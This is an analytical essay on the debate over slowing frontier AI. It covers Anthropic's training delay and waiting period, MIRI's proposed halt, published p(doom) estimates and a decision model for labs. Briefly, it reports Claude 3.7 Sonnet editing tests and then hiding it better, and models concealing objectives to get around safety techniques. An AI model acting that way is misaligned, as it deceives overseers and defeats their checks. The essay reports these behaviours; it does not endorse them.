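Anthropic committed only to letting in the outside evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) describes what they would get, including desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops and the right to publish their conclusions without its editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information but not findings that were merely embarrassing. Infobae objects that this lets outsiders check what Anthropic does but does not slow development. Limits on speed depended on competitors, who would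 also need an antitrust exemption before they could agree on any.

Amodei described four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause. He called the pause "unlikely", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, and wanted democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" so that they had room to slow down.

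One of the lower levels is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei compares it to SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles, and thinks such a limit is just about possible. The New Indian Express replies that satellites can count missiles, but nobody outside a company can see how quickly its models are improving one another. MIRI's proposal is much more drastic but would be easier to verify in this respect, because inspectors can count chips.

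### The delay and the waiting period

On 30 November, Amodei published the second part of his essay and announced measures that did not depend on competitors. Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November but had put this off until January, a delay of six weeks or more, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that no incident had caused the delay, and that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work.

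The other main measure is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research that aims to make future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

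How much a company would be slowed by waiting to use a new model depends on how much better that model is at research than the old one, which the company can still use. Suppose research goes twice as fast with the old model as it would without AI, and 2.5 times as fast with the new one. During the wait, the company does 20% less research than it could have done with the new model, so it loses about 3 days' work in a 14-day wait and 18 days' work in a 90-day wait. If the new model made research go ten times as fast as it would without AI, the company would lose about 11 days' work in the shorter wait and 72 in the longer one.

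The rule would therefore hardly affect ordinary progress, and would slow a company most when its models were speeding up research most. It would give people time to study a new model before it helped to build the next, though 14 days is not long. According to Global News, Anthropic's wait differs from the one Amodei recommends because of pressure from investors.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race this close, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. It adds that the company alone decides when the work is good enough, and also decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capability research. Anthropic had already told investors about the delay in a prospectus on 26 October, and the blogger accepts that something was delayed because false statements there carry legal risk. In the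 meantime, Anthropic had released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

Embedded evaluators could check some of this. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic and OpenAI deserve credit for letting them in, but says the companies have not given them full employee access because the companies also have trade secrets to protect.

Google did not slow down with them. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last one ranks first on an index of coding agents. Its chief executive of AI, Demis Hassabis, had supported Amodei's September proposal. Judging by releases, agreement that the industry should slow down had little effect on a competitor that had not promised anything, as we would expect from Amodei's argument about lone pauses.

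### What still separates pacing from a halt

Amodei's November essay also outlines a law. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, it would require companies to assess a new model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and before release. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model, and regulators could block its training, use or release. Amodei prefers a rule that nobody may train or release models above certain capability levels unless their safety has improved to match, whereas MIRI would cap computing power. A qualified agency would set those levels. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed thresholds of his own on 22 November.

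| | Anthropic's own measures | The law Amodei proposes | MIRI's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Anthropic | A US agency | A council led by the United States and China |
| What stops? | Pretraining of the next model, some releases, and early use of new models to build others | Models whose capabilities have outrun their safety | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and research towards superintelligence |
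| What ends it? | Anthropic's satisfaction with its own progress | Adequate safety, or the end of a waiting period | People's ability to build superintelligence safely |
| How long does it last? | At least six weeks for pretraining and 14 days for each new model | 60 to 90 days for each wait, and no set time for unsafe models | Potentially decades |

The proposed law is closer to a halt than its name suggests. The agency could block any model that passed a threshold until someone showed that it was safe enough. With a low threshold and a demanding standard of proof, this would stop frontier development in the United States at once, but with a high threshold or an easy standard, it might never stop anything. Amodei doesn't specify the threshold or the standard, so his plan could lead to either result.

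MIRI's agreement would make large training runs illegal until the council had reason to allow them, whereas Amodei would let companies continue until an agency had reason to stop them. If tests missed a danger, companies could go on to train a more capable model under Amodei's plan. MIRI's ban could prevent this because it would apply even without evidence of danger, but people would also go without models that would have been safe.

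Both plans give officials great power over a valuable technology. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complains in the Freedom Bunker article that Amodei writes a great deal about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the regulators who could switch it off. He also suspects that established companies would shape the rules to keep out competitors. The worry is greater for a council of two governments with authority over all the world's chips.

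A US law would not bind China, which affects how long an agency could hold a model back. Amodei wants chip controls to preserve the American lead, but he estimates that the lead is rarely longer than a year. The agency could wait a few months for researchers to make a blocked model safe, but if they needed five years, it would have to decide whether to keep blocking the model while Chinese developers overtook the American ones. Anthropic faced a smaller version of that choice in February and decided not to commit to pausing if it lacked a significant lead.

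## The odds each side accepts

An agency or company choosing between holding a model back and losing its lead needs to estimate the danger of each option. People in AI call an estimate of the overall danger a "p(doom)", short for probability of doom. Lab leaders have published figures higher than anyone would accept for an aircraft, yet they keep building. Their reasoning depends less on these figures than on what they expect to happen if they stop.

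### The published estimates

Amodei gave his best-known estimate of AI risk on 17 September 2025, the day after MIRI's book came out. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that when an interviewer at a conference in Washington asked for his p(doom), he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". He defined neither phrase. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that people use "doom" for several kinds of catastrophe, including terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Amodei's 25% may include disasters in which an AI does what somebody tells it to do.

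Others have since given Amodei's figure a narrower meaning. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, gives it as a 10 to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity. Soares, in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), describes it as a 5 to 25% chance that AI kills everyone. Neither description matches what Amodei said in Washington, though Nolan and Soares may have had other interviews in mind.

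Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was more specific when he backed Coxon's resignation post on 9 September 2026. TechSpot (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "could kill all humans" and putting the odds at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. According to GDN Online, he considered the risk from existing models low but worried about future systems that improve themselves.

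MacAskill gave his range in a written reply to Bensinger after the book came out. He called the risk of an AI takeover "high, but not extremely high" (for example, 1 to 40%) and put his own estimate between 1 and 10%, depending on what one means. A takeover is a different event from the one Hubinger estimated, because it need not kill anyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain that everyone will die if someone builds superintelligence with roughly present methods and understanding. Soares called building it that way soon a "death sentence". Mowshowitz agrees with their book's claim if "probably" is added before "dies". IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* reports that Soares also puts the unconditional chance of human extinction within the next decade above 50%.

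| Who | When | Figure | Event | Condition or deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade |
| MacAskill | Late 2025 | 1–40%, his own 1–10% | AI takes over | None stated |
| Soares | October 2026 | More than 50% | Humans die out | Within a decade |
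| Yudkowsky and Soares | September 2025 | Near certainty, without a number | Everyone dies | If anyone builds superintelligence with present methods |

The condition in the last row makes a large difference. Someone who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone with a probability of 95%, but sees only a 25% chance that anyone will build it within a decade, would put the risk for the decade at about 24%. That is close to Amodei's figure, even though this person agrees with the book. For Soares to reach 50% from the same 95%, he must see at least a 53% chance that someone will build superintelligence in time.

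The wording of a question also affects the odds people give. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, describes a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. When the question specified that this would happen because people lost control of AI, the typical answer rose to 10%. The broader question should have received an answer at least as high as the narrower one, so at least part of the difference must come from how people respond to questions.

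The estimates aren't independent of one another either. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, puts the chance of extinction at 10 to 20%, a figure he calls a gut feeling, according to IBTimes UK. Clearer Thinking reports that Soares says Hinton has put his personal figure closer to 50% and lowered it partly out of respect for colleagues who disagree. If other experts also adjust their estimates toward their colleagues' views, agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems.

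Even a precise and honest p(doom) is not enough for a lab to decide whether to continue or withdraw, because it combines the danger of the technology with a guess about how people, including the lab, will behave. The lab needs a separate estimate for each choice.

### When withdrawing beats continuing

A simple model of the choice needs four numbers:

- *p* is the risk of disaster if careful labs continue.
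- *q* is the risk if they withdraw and others build the technology.
- *r* is the risk after a successful halt.
- *h* is the chance that withdrawing to seek a halt brings one about.

If careful labs continue, the risk is *p*. If they withdraw, it is *h* × *r* + (1 − *h*) × *q*, because they either get the halt or leave the field to others. Withdrawing is better when the second figure is lower than *p*. Provided that *q* is larger than *r*, this happens when:

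*h* > (*q* − *p*) / (*q* − *r*)

The top of the fraction is how much safety careful labs add by staying, and the bottom is how much better a halt would be than leaving the technology to others. The less the labs add and the more a halt would help, the smaller the chance of a halt needs to be to justify withdrawing.

The table applies this to two invented cases. The hopeful case resembles Amodei's outlook, and the grim case resembles MIRI's, but neither side has published these inputs. The other rows change one input at a time.

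| Case | *p* | *q* | *r* | *h* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 50% |
| Hopeful, with less careful labs | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 25% |
| Hopeful, with more dangerous rivals | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 78% |
| Hopeful, with a leaky halt | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 91% |
| Grim | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 3% |
| Grim, with much more effective labs | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 55% |
| Grim, with more dangerous rivals | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 6% |
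| Grim, with a leaky halt | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 29% |

In the hopeful case, a careful lab should withdraw only if doing so would make a halt more likely than not. In the grim case, a 3% chance of a halt is enough to justify withdrawing. Two people who hold these different beliefs could agree about the politics, both putting *h* at 10%, for example, and still give a lab opposite advice.

The case for withdrawing depends on how much careful labs can reduce the risk, not just on how high the risk is. If they could reduce it from 97% to 60%, the situation would still be terrible, but a lab would need a higher chance of a halt to justify withdrawing than in the hopeful case. The required chance is low in the grim case because careful labs hardly reduce the risk. MIRI's argument therefore relies heavily on its claim that nobody can align a superintelligence with present methods. If that is true,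 it hardly matters which company builds one first.

The threshold can also fall below zero. If a careful lab speeds up the race enough to make disaster more likely than it would be without the lab, *q* is lower than *p*, and the lab should withdraw even if there is no chance of a halt. Mowshowitz makes a similar argument when he complains that Anthropic races to raise everyone's standards.

### Building while campaigning for a halt

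The model assumes that a lab has to withdraw to seek a halt. But a lab could also keep building while publicly asking governments to stop everyone, including itself.

Soares told Clearer Thinking that a single lab shutting down would not end the race. He wants the heads of all AI companies to say that the work is very dangerous, that they continue because they think they are a better bet than their competitors, and that the world would be better off if governments shut all of them down. He thinks this follows from what some of them already say about the odds.

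If *k* is the chance that a lab could bring about a halt while it continued to build, the condition for withdrawing becomes:

*h* > (*q* − *p*) / (*q* − *r*) + *k* × (*p* − *r*) / (*q* − *r*)

With *k* at 10%, the threshold rises from 50% to 55% in the hopeful case and from 3% to about 13% in the grim one. So withdrawing has to raise the chance of a halt, compared with campaigning from inside, by 45 percentage points in the hopeful case and about 3 in the grim one.

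It is hard to say how much withdrawing would add. Axios reports that the resignation post of a single researcher, Coxon, drew more than 110 million views on X. If a whole company gave up its business over the same worry, the move would be much harder to dismiss as a publicity stunt. But the company would soon have no frontier models to study, and officials would have less reason to listen to it. When Amodei called for pacing three days after Hubinger's post, LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026) reported support from both Altman and Musk, who might have paid less attention to him if his company had already withdrawn.

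Nolan reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 people at frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Amodei is campaigning only for pacing.

Hinton is sceptical of the whole strategy. In Channel 4 News' *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, he asks whether someone should work for a company that worries more about safety, in the hope that it gets there first, or "just try and slow everything down anyway". He favours slowing down. The two are compatible in principle, but a company that makes its money from frontier AI may find it hard to campaign wholeheartedly for frontier development to stop. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), his reading of the company's investor prospectus, Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that the company claims it will lose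 to its rivals without it.

### What a delay would cost

The model so far includes only disasters, but Amodei also counts what people lose by waiting. In his September essay, quoted in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), he argued that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

MIRI agrees that the benefits could be enormous. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, says in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) that almost all the greatest improvements in human welfare came from people applying their intelligence to technology and problems. He thinks a superintelligence that people could steer would make possible abundance on a scale they could not otherwise reach. He and Amodei differ over what people should risk to get it sooner.

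To add this to the model, let a good future with AI be worth 1 and a disaster be worth 0. A good future that arrives only after a long halt is worth 1 − *d*, where *d* is the share of its value that the delay destroys. The condition for withdrawing, without the option of campaigning from inside, is now:

*h* > (*q* − *p*) / (*q* − *r* − *d* × (1 − *r*))

If the delay destroys 10% of the value, the threshold in the hopeful case rises from 50% to 95%. With an 11% loss, withdrawing is worse even if it is certain to cause a halt. In the grim case, a 10% loss hardly moves the threshold, and even a 50% loss raises it only to about 6%. Someone who expects careful labs to succeed can therefore reasonably care a great deal about delay, while someone who expects them to fail has little reason to, because there would be few benefits to postpone.

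The size of *d* depends on whose lives count. Roughly 60 million people die each year. Suppose, generously, that advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, so that each year of delay means 30 million more deaths. In the hopeful case, a successful halt reduces the risk from 15% to 5%. If a disaster would kill all of the 8 billion or so people alive today, this reduction saves 800 million lives on average, as many as would be lost in about 27 years of delay. In the grim case, the halt reduces the risk from 95% to 30% and saves 5.2 billion lives on average, as many as would be lost in about 170 years of delay.

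MIRI thinks a halt might take decades, so in the hopeful case the decision is close if only people alive today count, but much less close if future generations count too. Extinction would prevent all of those generations from existing, whereas a delay would only mean that some of them lived before the benefits arrived. MIRI relies on this when it replies that people lose little by waiting if the alternative is extinction. Amodei can answer that he does not share MIRI's assumption that extinction is the alternative.

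Soares calls the choice between racing ahead and never getting the benefits a "false dichotomy." He wants people to learn how to point AI at good ends before going forward. IBTimes UK reports that he would redirect research towards specific applications such as cancer treatment and safer self-driving cars. If such systems could deliver a good part of the medical benefits without being superintelligent, fewer people would die because of a halt. It is uncertain how much they could deliver, since Amodei's hopes rest mainly on general systems that can do the work of many scientists at once.

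If a lasting dictatorship counts as a disaster, Amodei's worry about authoritarian powers is a reason to raise *q*, the risk when careful labs leave the field to others. A halt that bound every country would remove much of that risk, but secret violations by one country could make it worse. Soares doesn't think it matters much who builds a superintelligence, because he expects the builder to lose control of it.

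An average over outcomes also leaves out consent. Axios compares the labs to an aircraft maker whose head of safety tells passengers before take-off that the next generation of planes has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. People can't opt out of a superintelligence the way passengers can get off a plane. Even if continuing were the better gamble, a company would need to explain why it has the right to make that gamble for everyone else. Soares thinks lab leaders who believe they are gambling with other people's lives should say so and ask governments not to allow it.

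### Money and the labs' estimates

The people who judge that continuing is worth the risk also profit from it. Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading on 19 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). NPR reports that each of the seven co-founders has a stake worth more than $20 billion. The company's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average.

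Anthropic has an oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, that can appoint four of its seven directors and is supposed to protect its mission. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over whether to delay a model for more safety tests, the founders and employees could ally against the trust and neutralise its control. At the stock market launch, Amodei answered such worries by promising that the company would not bend to business or political pressure, and said that its stronger financial position strengthened its resolve. He could cite the restrictions on Mythos as evidence, though Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, said Anthropic had accepted that delay when it felt it was "leading the pack".

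Critics disagree about whether financial interests would raise or lower the estimates. Axios notes that many people took Hubinger's post as calculated "fear marketing" before the stock market launch, meant to suggest that a product that might end the world must be powerful. Bourgon is unconvinced because he can't think of another industry that advertised by saying its product might cause human extinction. He also points out that most of the people who run these companies were worried about AI before they ran them. Hubinger also said that his employer had no plan to solve the problem, which would be an odd thing to tell prospective investors.

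Others think the labs understate the danger. According to LBC, Coxon says that many executives and senior researchers soften their words in the press to sound sensible. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, said, speaking for himself, that more senior employees are more concerned. Anthropic's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but Mowshowitz thinks the company still plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, because it wants to look as much like a normal business as possible.

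The formula suggests that a biased lab could admit to a high p(doom) and still carry on, provided it believed that *q* was higher. The belief most exposed to wishful thinking is therefore that competitors would do worse. Coxon says Anthropic's staff want to get there first because they think no rival would act as responsibly. This belief flatters the people who hold it and justifies their jobs, and staff at a competing lab could believe the same about themselves. It may still be true of Anthropic, but outsiders have much more evidence about what Anthropic's models do than about how much worse the world's prospects would be without the company.

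Even an impartial lab may find *p* harder to estimate over time. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result".

### MIRI and evidence against its view

Barnett and colleagues accuse MIRI of holding a theory that nothing could refute, and Collier makes a similar complaint. Critics can also point to Yudkowsky's past claim, recalled by Shariatmadari (2025) in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Shariatmadari adds that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right, and that readers should watch their own reasoning because they have every incentive to disbelieve the book.

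Soares answers the charge of unfalsifiability with a story about choosing a dictator. Some people fear that a candidate would become a despot, so others propose letting him run a small village for a week while they watch. He behaves very well. But a would-be despot who wanted the job would behave well too, so the week shows very little about what he would do with an army. Soares says the charge is unfair when the only safe experiment can't tell a would-be despot from a good ruler.

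He adds that evidence for his view is accumulating, citing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which apologised when users caught it editing the tests on programming tasks, then did it again and hid it better. But if such cases support his theory, investigations that find none must weaken it. Suppose a model with bad goals would show misconduct in 40% of investigations and a model with good goals in 20%. Someone who initially thinks bad goals are 50% likely should move to 67% after an investigation finds misconduct, and to 43% after one finds none. The village story explains why the drop is small, but there should still be one.

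About a decade ago, Soares thought the field might develop AI whose workings people understood. He told Clearer Thinking that he also had not expected an AI as broadly useful as ChatGPT to be so limited in other ways. That surprise might have made him more hopeful, since it gave people capable systems to study long before superintelligence. Instead, he stopped doing technical research and wrote the book, mainly because AI was advancing much faster than alignment research. He stopped paying into his retirement account about ten years ago, which suggests that he means what he says.

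MIRI's Bensinger also complains that Amodei and like-minded people assume alignment is under control unless someone proves it can't be done, but assume governments can't cooperate unless someone proves they can. In the model, these assumptions give a low *p* and a low *h*, both of which favour continuing. MIRI is open to the same complaint in reverse, because it expects alignment research to fail although that research is unfinished, and it hopes for a treaty that lacks political support.

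Bensinger also argues that it is hard to be more than 90% confident that the race will end well, and that even a 10% chance of ruin is far too high. MacAskill replied that he knew of nobody who put the risk at 10% and also thought a global halt was the only way to reduce it. At that level, he would rather try many measures that each help a little, including ways to slow AI development when it begins to accelerate itself. A 10% risk is a strong reason to act, but it does not settle whether a halt would reduce the risk more than those measures would.
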